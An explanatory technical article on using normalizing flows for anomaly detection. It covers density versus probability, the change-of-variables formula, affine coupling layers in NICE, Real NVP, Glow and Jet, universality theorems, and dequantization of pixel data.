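# Normalizing flows for anomaly detection: exact likelihoods from affine coupling layers, and where they mislead

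## Density, likelihood and anomaly scores

Anomaly detection means finding inputs that differ from normal examples, such as a flawed part on an assembly line, a seizure in a medical recording, or a selfie uploaded to a program that classifies food. A normalizing flow, one tool for this task, is an invertible and differentiable neural network that maps data to a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. Because the map is invertible, a short formula gives the exact probability density that the trained network assigns to any input. To build a detector, one trains the flow on normal data, computes the density of each new input, and flags those with low density.

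Training uses normal examples only, mostly out of necessity. Faults are rare, and the ones that matter most may be of a kind nobody has seen yet, so an ordinary two-class classifier would have little to learn from. The detector needs a score and a cutoff instead. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, gives the usual rule: reject an input when its score reaches a threshold, accept it otherwise. For a flow the natural score is the negative log-likelihood, −log p(x), where p(x) is the density that the trained flow assigns to the input x. (Researchers call this density a "likelihood" even when x has nothing to do with the training data.)

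### Anomalies and out-of-distribution inputs

Much of the relevant research is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and OOD otherwise. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two fields by how they treat normal data. Anomaly detection treats it as a single whole, however many kinds of object it contains. OOD detection developed around classifiers, which must still sort the known classes correctly while rejecting images from classes absent from their training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds that anomaly detection usually works without class labels and looks for perceptual oddities, while OOD detection looks for new categories.

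Researchers often use these terms more loosely than the definitions above. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) notes that some studies use "anomaly", "novelty", "outlier" and "out-of-distribution" interchangeably. Its own example of an anomaly is a zebra among horses, which Lu and colleagues would presumably count as a new category. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also finds the terms used interchangeably, despite differences in how the problems are formulated.

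For a flow, the distinction mostly disappears. A flow has no classes to sort, and Yang and colleagues exempt density-based methods from the requirement to classify. The same trained flow and score serve both purposes, and only the test data change, from scratched parts in one case to a different image collection in the other. The remaining question is which differences should count. Yang and colleagues distinguish a semantic shift (a new kind of object) from a covariate shift (the same kind of object with a changed appearance, such as a sketch in place of a photograph). A density over pixels provides no basis for separating the two, since nothing in its training marks some changes as important and others as harmless.

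### Density and probability

A density is probability per unit of length, or of area or volume in higher dimensions. The probability that a continuous quantity falls within a range is the integral of its density over that range, and the probability of any exact value is zero. A number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5 has a density of 2 throughout that range, because the total probability, 2 × 0.5, must be 1. A density can therefore exceed 1, and a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 peaks at about 3.99. Densities also depend on units. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres divides its density by 1,000 but leaves every probability unchanged.

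Densities can take extreme values in high dimensions. In *NICE*, Dinh, Krueger and Bengio (2014) trained an early flow on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image, after rescaling the pixel values to lie between 0 and 1. The average log-likelihood on test digits was 1980.50 in natural logarithms, which corresponds to a density of about 10^860. A probability cannot exceed 1, but a density can be this large because the region where it is so high has a minute volume. Each pixel takes one of 256 grey levels, so a single digital image occupies a cell of volume 256^−784, or about 10^−1888. Multiplying the density by this volume gives the image a probability of roughly 10^−1028.

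### The change-of-variables formula

A flow computes its density by tracking how the map stretches space. In one dimension, let z = f(x), with f smooth and strictly increasing. A narrow interval of width dx around x maps to an interval of width f′(x)·dx around z. Whatever probability lay in the first interval now lies in the second, so p_X(x)·dx = p_Z(z)·f′(x)·dx. Dividing by dx, and taking the absolute value so that decreasing maps fit too, gives

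p_X(x) = p_Z(f(x)) · |f′(x)|

Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1, with density 1, and z = f(x) = 2x. The map doubles the interval's length while the total probability stays at 1, so the density of z is 1/2. The formula multiplies this by the derivative of f, which is 2, to recover the original density of 1.

Suppose a sensor's normal readings follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 0.5. The map f(x) = 2(x − 10) turns them into a standard Gaussian, and its slope is 2 everywhere. A reading of 10 maps to z = 0 and has log-density −0.919 + log 2 ≈ −0.23. Readings of 11 and 12 map to z = 2 and z = 4, with log-densities of about −2.23 and −8.23. A detector with a cutoff at −5 would accept the reading of 11 and reject the reading of 12.

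With a constant slope, the ranking depends only on the value of z each input maps to. A neural network's slope varies from input to input, so the ranking also depends on the slope. Suppose one input maps to z = 1 with a slope of 1, and another maps to z = −1 with a slope of 3. The Gaussian density is the same at both values of z, so the second input has three times the density of the first.

In D dimensions the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x, the Jacobian J, takes the place of the slope, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f expands a small volume around x. In logarithms:

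log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log|det J|

The output z = f(x) is the latent vector. When p_Z is a standard Gaussian, the first term equals −½‖z‖² − (D/2)·log 2π, so it falls as z moves away from the origin. The second term is the log-determinant, or volume term. If f chains several maps, their log-determinants add up.

Training adjusts the network to make this sum as large as possible on average over the normal data. Dinh and colleagues point out that without the volume term, a network could raise its likelihood arbitrarily by contracting the data, which pushes every input towards the peak of the Gaussian. The volume term penalises this contraction exactly. Shrinking a 3,072-dimensional input tenfold in every direction lowers the term by 3,072 × log 10, or about 7,070. *STARFlow* (2025), which presents a flow for generating images, describes the two terms in the same way, as a reward for sending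 data to high-density regions and a penalty on local shrinkage.

The obstacle is computing the determinant, because the number of operations grows as D³ for a general D × D matrix. With 3,072 dimensions, that is roughly 3 × 10^10 operations per image for each layer. The flows discussed here avoid this by using coupling layers, whose log-determinant is a sum.

### Low density as a sign of novelty

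Treating low density as a sign of novelty is much older than flows. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Christopher Bishop noted that it is hard to demonstrate that a trained network will stay reliable in routine industrial use, and that inputs unlike its training data are a likely source of errors. He proposed a quantitative measure of novelty and tested it on a system that monitors oil flow in pipelines. The same year, in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, Roberts and Tarassenko fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the normal states of a system and used it to detect epileptic seizures. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues restate Bishop's idea in modern terms, as fitting a density model to the training inputs and refusing to predict wherever the density is too low, since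 the predictor probably saw too few examples there.

Flows are appealing for anomaly detection partly because a density must integrate to 1, so when training raises it on the normal examples, it has to fall somewhere else. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) gives this as the reason to expect flows to work, but notes that the constraint doesn't determine where the remaining probability goes, so two models can fit the normal data equally well and still assign different densities to points outside it.

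Hypothesis testing provides a more formal case for using low density as an anomaly score. In *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) recall that, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the optimal test when both distributions are known thresholds the ratio of their densities, here p_anomaly(x)/p_normal(x). If anomalies are spread evenly over the whole input space, the numerator is constant, and thresholding the ratio is equivalent to thresholding p_normal(x) alone. Low density is therefore the optimal criterion for these anomalies, but only a heuristic for others. An image drawn uniformly from the space of all possible images looks like television static, unlike the anomalies that people care about in practice, such as a house number, a face or a scratched part.

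### Why flows looked suited to the task

Bishop's proposal needs a good density model, but classical ones such as histograms and kernel density estimates often fail in very high dimensions, as Duarte and colleagues note. Neural generative models do scale, but two of the best-known families do not provide the density value that the proposal requires.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) models an input x as the noisy output of a decoder network applied to a hidden vector z. Its likelihood is an integral over every z that could have produced x, p(x) = ∫ p(x|z)·p(z) dz, which can't be computed for a large network. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, describes the standard workaround. A second network, the encoder, generates plausible values of z for the given x, and Jensen's inequality then gives a lower bound on log p(x), which training maximizes. The gap between the bound and the log-likelihood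 can differ from input to input, so anomaly scores based on the bound can rank inputs incorrectly. If input A has log-likelihood −100 and a gap of 1, and input B has −98 and a gap of 5, the bound is higher for A (−101) than for B (−103), even though B has the higher likelihood. Drawing more samples of z tightens the bound but takes more computation.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is less suited to likelihood-based scoring. It trains a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated samples from real ones, and the training doesn't use a likelihood. The generator typically starts from a low-dimensional noise vector, so its outputs lie on a thin surface inside the data space. Almost every real image therefore has density zero under the model, and a density threshold can't separate normal images from anomalies. Nalisnick and colleagues left GANs out of their comparison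 because evaluating their likelihood was an open problem.

A flow has neither defect, because one pass through the network gives the exact log-density of any input, whether or not it resembles the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues write that flows "seem to be ideal candidates" for OOD detection on these grounds. Autoregressive models, which predict each pixel from the pixels before it, also give exact likelihoods, but Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density Estimation Using Real NVP*, object that they generate samples slowly and have no natural latent representation. Slow sampling hardly matters for anomaly scoring, but the latent vector is useful because it splits each likelihood into a Gaussian term and a volume term that one can inspect separately when a score looks wrong.

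### AUROC and bits per dimension

Any cutoff trades missed anomalies against false alarms, so researchers usually compare detectors across all cutoffs. They vary the cutoff, plot the fraction of normal inputs accepted against the fraction of anomalies accepted, and measure the area under this receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC equals the probability that a random normal input scores as more normal than a random anomaly. For example, if three normal inputs have log-likelihoods of −3, −4 and −6, and two anomalies have −5 and −9, the detector orders five of the six pairs correctly, all except −6 against −5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that anomalies tend to score as more normal than normal inputs.

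AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so density, log-density and negated bits per dimension all give the same value. It does not determine where to put the cutoff or how many alarms will be false when one input in ten thousand is an anomaly.

Bits per dimension is the usual unit for the likelihood itself:

bits per dimension = −log p(x) / (D · log 2)

A lower score in bits per dimension means that the model assigns the data a higher likelihood. For images, researchers usually measure pixel values in grey levels, so that each level is one unit wide and the density approximates the probability of the digital image. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 levels at every pixel would score 8. The MNIST result of NICE, the 2014 flow, is about 4.36 once converted from its pixel scale of 0 to 1.

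Small differences in bits per dimension correspond to very large differences in density. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Dinh and colleagues reached 3.49 bits per dimension with Real NVP, and Kingma and Dhariwal (2018) reached 3.35 with *Glow*. Over the 3,072 dimensions of an image, the gap of 0.14 adds up to about 430 bits, so the density of a typical test image is about 2^430 times higher under Glow. Both figures were measured on in-distribution test images, so they don't show how either model would score anything else.

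### The models and the image sets

NICE (2014) uses layers that shift one part of the input by an amount computed from the other part. These layers leave volume unchanged, and a single rescaling follows at the end. Real NVP (2016) lets every such layer scale as well as shift, so the volume term can vary from input to input. Glow (2018) keeps that layer but replaces the fixed reordering of image channels between layers with a learned one, called a 1×1 convolution. Later flows, such as *STARFlow*, use transformers, the architecture behind language models. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (2026) describes the design, in which each transformer block still outputs a shift and a scale for every piece of the image.

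Five image sets recur in the experiments:

- CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, each 32×32 pixels with three colour channels, hence 3,072 dimensions.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains colour photographs of house numbers in the same format.
- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, which Dinh and colleagues cropped and shrank to 64×64 pixels.
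- FashionMNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothing, 28×28 pixels each.
- MNIST contains the handwritten digits, also 28×28 and greyscale.

A flow accepts inputs of one fixed size, so datasets with matching image formats make convenient pairs, such as CIFAR-10 with SVHN or FashionMNIST with MNIST. Yang and colleagues give CIFAR-10 against SVHN as an example of an OOD benchmark. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher likelihood to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, even though people can easily tell the two datasets apart.

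## Building the flow from affine coupling layers

A flow needs a map whose inverse and Jacobian determinant are both easy to compute, and in an ordinary neural network neither is. An affine coupling layer makes both easy to compute by copying part of its input unchanged and using that copy to compute the change to the rest. Real NVP and Glow stack these layers, with some rescaling and reordering in between, so the likelihood of an image under either model depends mostly on two neural networks inside each layer.

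### One layer, step by step

The layer splits its input x into two parts, x1 and x2, usually of equal size. The scale network s and the translation network t both take x1 as input, and each outputs one number for every element of x2. The layer then computes

y1 = x1

y2 = x2·exp(s(x1)) + t(x1)

where the multiplication and addition act element by element. Suppose x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 2, and the networks return s = log 3 ≈ 1.10 and t = −5. Then y1 = 0.5 and y2 = 2 × 3 − 5 = 1. The exponential keeps the scale factor above zero, so the layer can never multiply x2 by zero and lose it.

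Inverting the layer takes no more work than applying it. The output still contains x1, so one can run s and t on it again and undo the shift and the scaling:

x1 = y1

x2 = (y2 − t(y1))·exp(−s(y1))

In the example this gives (1 + 5)/3 = 2, the original value. Both directions run the networks s and t forwards and never invert them, so the networks can be of any kind and depth. Dinh and colleagues use deep convolutional networks in Real NVP and note that the hidden layers can have more features than the input.

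The determinant is just as easy. The Jacobian of the layer has four blocks:

```
J = |     I               0           |
    |  ∂y2/∂x1     diag(exp(s(x1)))   |
```

The upper right block is zero because y1 does not depend on x2. The lower right block is diagonal because each element of y2 depends on only one element of x2. All the complicated derivatives, those of s and t themselves, sit in the lower left block. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so this block has no effect on it. The diagonal consists of ones and of the scale factors exp(s_j(x1)), which gives

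log|det J| = Σ_j s_j(x1)

The volume term of a coupling layer is the sum of its scale network's outputs. For a CIFAR-10 image split in half, the sum has 1,536 terms. The translation network shifts points without changing volume, so it adds no terms to the sum.

### The layer as a prediction

Suppose the whole flow is one coupling layer and its output follows a standard Gaussian. The log-likelihood of x is then the Gaussian log-density of x1 plus, for each element of x2,

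−½·log 2π − ½·(x2·exp(s) + t)² + s

If we define μ = −t·exp(−s), the expression in brackets equals (x2 − μ)·exp(s), and the whole line becomes the log-density of a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation exp(−s). A coupling layer therefore predicts each element of x2 from x1, with a margin of error that narrows as s increases.

Take an element with the value x2 = 2.0. Its log-density depends on the predicted mean and on s as follows:

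| Predicted mean | s = 0 (standard deviation 1) | s = 2 (standard deviation 0.135) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | −0.92 | +0.81 |
| 1.0 | −1.42 | −26.2 |

Raising s from 0 to 2 adds about 1.7 to the log-density when the prediction is close, but lowers it by almost 25 when the prediction misses by 1.

The best value of s for a given error follows from a short calculation. Write r = x2 − μ for the residual. The part of the log-density that depends on s is s − ½·r²·exp(2s), and its derivative, 1 − r²·exp(2s), is zero when

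s = −log|r|

The optimal s is about 2.30 for a residual of 0.1 and 0 for a residual of 1. At the optimum, the log-density is −1.42 − log|r|, where r is the residual, so it rises by about 2.3 each time the residual shrinks tenfold.

The scale network can't reach this optimum for each input separately, because it receives x1 and not x2, and so has no access to the residual. It can only learn how large the residual usually is for inputs with a given x1. Draxler, Schwarz and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Role of a Single Coupling Layer in Affine Normalizing Flows* (2020), worked out the ideal solution. If x2 has conditional mean m and conditional standard deviation σ given x1, the best layer outputs (x2 − m)/σ. That corresponds to s = −log σ and t = −m/σ. Compared with leaving x2 as it is, this layer raises the average log-likelihood by

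½·(m² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

per element, averaged over x1. Shifting alone gains only the first term, ½·m². The rest comes from the scaling, and the last part of it grows without limit as σ approaches zero. With m = 0, the gain is about 1.8 for σ = 0.1 and 4.1 for σ = 0.01. Training thus pushes the two networks towards whatever in x1 makes x2 most predictable, and pushes s up wherever the predictions turn out to be reliable.

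Redundant data can therefore produce very high densities for trivial reasons. If one column of a table nearly duplicates another, a layer that copies the first column unchanged can predict the second almost perfectly. Before comparing density models on tabular data, Papamakarios, Pavlakou and Murray (2017), in *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation*, removed columns with a correlation above 0.98, along with columns of discrete values, to avoid "trivial high densities" that would make the comparison hard to interpret.

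### Stacking the layers

One layer is a weak model because it leaves x1 unchanged and can fit x2 only with a Gaussian around a predicted mean. Papamakarios and colleagues illustrate the second limitation with two variables. Let x2 be Gaussian with variance 4, and let x1 be Gaussian with mean x2²/4 and variance 1. Predicting x1 from x2 works perfectly because x1 is Gaussian given x2. Predicting x2 from x1 fails because x2 can have two separate peaks, which a single Gaussian can't fit. If x1 is 4, for example, x2 is probably near 4 or near −4. A one-layer model that predicted x2 from x1 fitted the data badly, while a stack of five layers learned the density.

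In a flow built from coupling layers, each layer changes the part that the previous layer copied. The volume terms of the layers add up, and inverting the flow means undoing the last layer first. In the NICE paper, which uses four layers, Dinh and colleagues show that two layers are enough to change every variable, but three are needed before every output can depend on every input. After two layers, an element of the second part still depends only on x1 and its own original value. The third layer makes it depend on the other elements of the second part as well.

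The Gaussian reading holds exactly only for the last layer of a stack, whose output is the latent vector. Later layers can reshape an earlier layer's output, so that output doesn't have to be Gaussian. The earlier layer's scale outputs still count in full towards the log-likelihood.

### Masks and scales for images

An image offers many ways to choose the two parts. Real NVP marks the copied part with a mask b, an array of ones and zeros the size of the image, and writes the layer as

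y = b·x + (1 − b)·(x·exp(s(b·x)) + t(b·x))

The layer leaves a pixel unchanged where b is 1, and scales and shifts it where b is 0. The networks receive b·x, in which the pixels to be changed are set to zero.

Dinh and colleagues use two masks. The checkerboard mask copies the pixels whose row and column numbers add up to an odd number. Every pixel that the layer changes then has only copied pixels directly above, below, left and right of it, and a network can predict it from these neighbours. The channel mask copies the first half of the channels at every position and changes the second half. (Kirichenko and colleagues later tried other masks to improve the detection of unfamiliar images.)

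A greyscale image has one channel and a colour image has three, which leaves few channels to split. Real NVP therefore includes a squeeze operation, which divides the image into 2×2 squares and stacks the four pixels of each square as separate channels. A 32×32 image with 3 channels becomes a 16×16 array with 12 channels. The squeeze only rearranges values, so it doesn't change volume. At each scale except the last, the model applies three coupling layers with alternating checkerboard masks, squeezes, and then applies three more with alternating channel masks. Dinh and colleagues arrange the channels so that the new split doesn't repeat the checkerboard split. The last scale has four checkerboard layers and no squeeze.

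Sending all 3,072 variables through every layer would take a lot of computation, so after each scale except the last the model sets half of the remaining variables aside. These go straight into the latent vector, where they are scored under the Gaussian, and the other half continues. For a CIFAR-10 image, 1,536 variables are set aside after the first scale, and a 16×16 array with 6 channels continues. Dinh and colleagues also split the variables this way so that layers near the input get a training signal directly from the variables set aside early, one that doesn't have to travel back through the whole stack.

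The variables that leave early carry fine local detail, and those that stay to the end carry coarser structure. To see how much meaning the coarse variables hold, Dinh and colleagues computed an image's latent vector, kept between 6.25% and 50% of it from the later scales, replaced the rest with random Gaussian values, and mapped the vector back to an image. They thought the latent variables captured graphic features more than higher-level concepts, probably because the model relies heavily on convolution.

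*Jet* (Kolesnikov, Pinto and Tschannen, 2024) simplifies this design considerably by dropping the scales and sending every variable through every layer. It cuts the image into patches and compares ways of splitting it. Splitting only between patches gave the worst likelihood, splitting only within patches was competitive, and using four within-patch layers for each between-patch layer worked best. The code performs the split as a matrix multiplication, which at half precision erases much of the random noise added to pixel values in training and makes the likelihoods too high. That step therefore runs at full precision.

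### Rescaling and mixing between layers

Deep stacks are hard to train, because activations can grow or shrink from layer to layer. Real NVP puts batch normalization after its coupling layers. It subtracts a mean μ̃ from each variable and divides by √(σ̃² + ε), where μ̃ and σ̃² are running estimates from recent training batches and ε is a small constant. This is a fixed rescaling of each variable, so its contribution to the log-determinant is simply

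−½·Σ_i log(σ̃_i² + ε)

Dinh and colleagues report that batch normalization allowed deeper stacks and reduced the instability that often comes with training a scale parameter. Papamakarios and colleagues saw the same benefits in their version of Real NVP. When they score test data, they use the mean and variance of the whole training set, so an input's score doesn't depend on the other inputs in its batch.

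Glow replaces batch normalization with a layer called actnorm. Kingma and Dhariwal trained on large images with only one image per processor, which makes batch statistics very noisy. Actnorm has one scale and one offset per channel. Their initial values give each channel mean 0 and variance 1 on the first batch, and they are then trained like any other parameters.

Glow's other addition is the 1×1 convolution. Glow splits only along channels, so something has to reshuffle them between layers, or the same half would remain unchanged throughout. Real NVP's reordering amounts to reversing the channels, whereas the 1×1 convolution multiplies the c channel values at every position by the same learned c×c matrix W. A permutation is a special case of such a matrix, but W can also blend channels. For an image of height h and width w, the volume term is

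h·w·log|det W|

The 1×1 convolution's weight matrix W is small, so its determinant takes little compute. Kingma and Dhariwal reduce the computation further by storing W as a product of a permutation matrix and two triangular matrices. They initialize W as a random rotation, which preserves volume. On CIFAR-10, they compared reversed channels, a fixed random shuffle and the 1×1 convolution in otherwise identical models, each with additive and with affine layers. The convolution reached the best likelihood in both cases and took about 7% more time. Affine layers converged faster than additive ones.

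The advantage seems to lie more in training than in what the model can express. Koehler, Mehta and Risteski proved in *Representational aspects of depth and conditioning in normalizing flows* (2020) that 24 pairs of coupling layers with a fixed split are enough to reproduce any invertible linear map with a positive determinant. Some maps need at least three pairs, and their tests on random matrices suggested that the true number is closer to three than to 24. Jet omits learned mixing. Adding it back made the likelihood on 64×64 photographs slightly worse, at 3.741 bits per dimension against 3.720, and adding only actnorm gave 3.727.

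After training, each of these extra layers has the same volume term for every input. Under Real NVP or Glow, any difference between two images' volume terms therefore comes from the scale networks and any nonlinear transformation of the pixels before the first layer. Dinh and colleagues apply such a transformation, a logit function that stretches the range between black and white to the whole number line, and include its effect in the likelihood.

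### Choosing the scale and translation networks

In theory, s can be any function, but leaving its output unbounded is dangerous in practice because an output of 20 multiplies x2 by nearly 500 million. Real NVP passes the output of s through a hyperbolic tangent, which confines it to the range from −1 to 1, and then multiplies it by a learned scale. It leaves t unbounded. Jet limits the scale factor to between 0 and 2 by using a sigmoid function times 2. Each layer can therefore add at most log 2 ≈ 0.69 per element to the log-likelihood through its volume term. A single layer also can't predict with a standard deviation below 0.5, so a smaller one takes several layers. Jet adds its shift before scaling, as (x2 + b)·scale, so the predicted mean is −b and doesn't depend on the scale network.

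Glow and Jet set the last-layer weights of these networks to zero at the start of training. In Glow this gives s = 0 and t = 0, so every coupling layer begins as the identity map. Jet computes the scale as twice a sigmoid, so an input of 0 gives a scale of 1. Kingma and Dhariwal found that zero initialization helps with very deep networks, and Kolesnikov and colleagues found it enough for a stable start without actnorm.

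The type of network depends on the data. For images, Real NVP uses residual convolutional networks, which have shortcut connections around groups of layers. Glow uses a single network to produce both s and t, with three convolutions and 512 channels in between. A convolution applies the same small filter at every position, so it detects local patterns wherever they occur and has almost no information about location. Dinh and colleagues show this by generating images two and ten times larger than any in the training set, in which the model continued the scene like a texture.

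Tables have no such geometry, so fully connected networks are the usual choice. Papamakarios and colleagues use one network for s, with hyperbolic tangent hidden units, and another for t, with rectified linear hidden units, a combination they found to work best. Their layers alternate between copying the odd-numbered and the even-numbered columns. On MNIST images, this general-purpose version with ten coupling layers reached an average log-likelihood of −1,370.7, no better than the −1,366.9 of a single Gaussian fitted to the training data. A coupling flow without convolutions can evidently be a poor density model for images.

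Jet uses transformers for s and t, and in the paper's comparison they clearly beat convolutions with the same amount of computation. The depth of these networks mattered more than the number of coupling layers. A model with 32 coupling layers and four transformer blocks in each did much better than one with 128 coupling layers and one block in each, although the two need about the same computation. After training on a large collection of photographs and some further training on CIFAR-10, Jet reached 3.02 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, compared with Glow's 3.35. Part of that improvement must come from the photographs, which Glow didn't have.

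### NICE, Real NVP and autoregressive flows

NICE is the special case with s = 0 in every layer, apart from its final rescaling. Dinh and colleagues considered an affine version in the 2014 paper but preferred the additive one for numerical stability. In terms of prediction, every layer has a standard deviation fixed at 1, so it can learn the expected value but not how the uncertainty varies with the input.

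A layer of a masked autoregressive flow (MAF) processes the variables in order and computes the scale and shift of each one from all the variables before it, whereas a coupling layer computes every scale and shift from the same copied half. The Jacobian is still triangular, and its log-determinant is again a sum. Real NVP is a special case of MAF, because a MAF layer becomes a coupling layer when the log-scale and shift are zero for the first half of the variables and depend only on that half for the rest.

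The added flexibility makes sampling slow. When the model scores an existing input, all the input's values are available, so a network with suitably masked connections can compute every scale and shift in one pass. When the model generates an input, it must compute the values one at a time, because each scale and shift depends on the values before it. Inverse autoregressive flows compute the scales and shifts from earlier latent values instead, which makes sampling fast but scoring existing inputs slow.

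| Flow | What determines the change to a variable | Passes to score an input | Passes to sample one |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE | copied half; shift only | 1 | 1 |
| Real NVP, Glow | copied half; scale and shift | 1 | 1 |
| Masked autoregressive flow | all earlier variables | 1 | D |
| Inverse autoregressive flow | all earlier latent values | D | 1 |

For 32×32 colour images, a masked autoregressive flow (MAF) would take 3,072 passes to draw one sample but only one to score an image, which is all an anomaly detector needs to do. Inverse autoregressive flows are a bad fit because they are slow at scoring.

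Papamakarios and colleagues found that MAF had a higher test likelihood than their fully connected Real NVP on four tabular datasets, a set of small image patches, MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the best log-likelihoods were 3,049 nats for MAF and 2,576 for Real NVP, a gap of about 0.22 bits per dimension. Real NVP also needed 1.3 to 2 times as many parameters as a MAF of comparable size. They caution that their Real NVP isn't comparable to the original, which was designed for images.

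### What coupling layers can represent

Each affine coupling layer scales and shifts only half the variables. Whether enough layers can approximate any distribution depends on how one measures the distance between model and data. Maximum-likelihood training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log p_data(x) − log p_model(x) over the data. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, is much more lenient. A thousand narrow, evenly spaced spikes are close to a uniform distribution in Wasserstein distance, yet the two densities differ enormously at almost every point. The KL divergence is more relevant for a detector that thresholds densities, although it averages only over normal data.

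The early universality theorems used lenient standards of approximation. In *Coupling-based Invertible Neural Networks Are Universal Diffeomorphism Approximators* (2020), Teshima, Ishikawa and colleagues proved that affine coupling layers, combined with invertible linear maps, can approximate any sufficiently smooth invertible function on a bounded region. They can therefore approximate any distribution in the sense that averages of well-behaved functions converge. This is true even if each layer changes only one variable. The researchers add that the result may not carry over to the usual Glow for images, because its convolutions restrict the maps it can form. In *Universal approximation property of invertible neural networks* (2022), Ishikawa, Teshima and colleagues extended the framework to flows defined by differential equations.

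Koehler and colleagues showed that just three affine coupling layers can approximate a distribution with bounded support to within any Wasserstein distance ε. However, the resulting network is badly conditioned, meaning that it stretches some directions far more than others. The ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest grows at least as fast as 1/ε, which makes the network numerically useless when ε is small.

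Draxler, Wahl and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows*, found a further problem with that construction. Its scale functions are constants, so its volume term is the same for every input, and they proved that no family of constant-volume flows can approximate every distribution in KL divergence. For these flows, the change-of-variables formula becomes p(x) = C·p_Z(f(x)), with the same C everywhere. Training can bend and move the regions of high density, but the Gaussian fixes the volume at each density level, up to the factor C. Data spread almost evenly over a box have nearly all their volume at one density level, which is not true of any rescaled Gaussian. In one dimension, a constant-volume flow is an affine function, so its density is always Gaussian.

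A constant-volume flow also has the same number of peaks as its latent distribution, so with a Gaussian latent it can have only one, however many clusters the data contain. Draxler and colleagues trained such a flow on two-dimensional data with two clusters. It assigned the wrong density to both, very nearly as their theory predicted, and left a thin bridge of high density between them. An anomaly detector using this flow would classify a point on that bridge as normal. The theorem covers NICE, and also flows that scale individual variables but force the outputs of s to add up to a constant. Draxler and colleagues suggested learning the latent distribution, for instance by giving it several peaks, but did not test this.

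For ordinary affine layers, they proved that a sequence of flows with more and more coupling layers can produce a standard Gaussian from any continuous density that is positive everywhere and has a finite mean and variance. No layer stretches or shrinks distances by more than a fixed factor. The proof builds the flow one block at a time. Each block rotates the variables and then applies the coupling layer that reduces the loss most. As far as a finite network can, this layer sets the conditional mean of the variables it transforms to 0 and their conditional variance to 1. The total possible reduction in loss is finite, so the improvements must shrink towards zero. An improvement of exactly zero would mean that after any rotation, half of the variables have conditional mean 0 and variance 1 given the other half, which is true only of the standard Gaussian.

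The theorem measures convergence by the improvement that one more layer could bring. Draxler and colleagues conjecture that the KL divergence also goes to zero, and it fell steadily in their experiment, but they have not proved it. Results that use the KL divergence directly are narrower. Draxler, Schnörr and Köthe (2022), in *Whitening Convergence Rate of Coupling-based Normalizing Flows*, gave the first quantitative result for the maximum-likelihood loss, but only for removing correlations between variables. *Neural Variational Cut Posteriors without Upstream Data* (2025) gives approximation rates in KL divergence for flows that condition on additional information, and applies them to designs that use splines or monotone networks instead of the affine map.

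None of this determines how many layers a given dataset needs. Koehler and colleagues proved that a small, shallow ordinary network can generate some distributions close to mixtures of k Gaussians, but an invertible network with bounded stretching and p parameters per layer needs a depth of more than about k/p to approximate them. More flexible coupling functions such as splines can reduce the number of layers, because they can fit a non-Gaussian conditional distribution in one step. The benefit may be small for images. Draxler and colleagues point out that one colour value of a pixel, given the rest of the image, often has a simple, single-peaked distribution, which an affine layer can already fit reasonably well.

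## Training, scoring and setting a threshold

A flow-based detector needs normal examples for fitting the flow, deciding when to stop training, setting the cutoff, and measuring the false alarm rate. Using the same examples for two of these tasks tends to make the detector look better than it is, so the first step is to split the data. The next step is to convert the raw values into a form that a continuous density can describe.

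### Adding noise to discrete values

Pixel values are whole numbers, so training a flow directly on them has a degenerate solution in which the model puts a narrow spike of density on each whole number. Narrowing the spikes raises the likelihood without limit. A Gaussian spike with standard deviation σ has a peak density of 0.399/σ, so every tenfold narrowing adds about 2.3 to the log-likelihood per pixel. In a coupling layer, the scale network controls this narrowing. If a border pixel is black in every training image, the layer can predict it with zero residual r, and the scale network's optimal output, s = −log|r|, is infinite.

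Held-out images don't reveal the problem, because their pixels have whole-number values too. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, warn that the likelihood can become arbitrarily high even on test data. The score then depends mostly on how close the pixel values are to whole numbers, which doesn't distinguish anomalies from normal images.

The standard remedy, dequantization, adds random noise u to every value, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and redrawn each time the image comes up in training. Each digital image x becomes a small cube with sides one grey level long, and a spike narrower than the cube no longer pays. Theis and colleagues also show what the flow learns in this case. If q is the flow's density, the probability it gives to the digital image is the integral over the cube, Q(x) = ∫ q(x + u) du. By Jensen's inequality,

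average over u of log q(x + u) ≤ log Q(x)

Training on noisy images therefore raises a lower bound on the log-probability of the original images. Since Q(x) can't exceed 1, the average on the left can't exceed 0. If dequantized images, with pixel values measured in grey levels, give a negative average in bits per dimension, there is a bug in the code, most likely missing noise or a missing Jacobian term.

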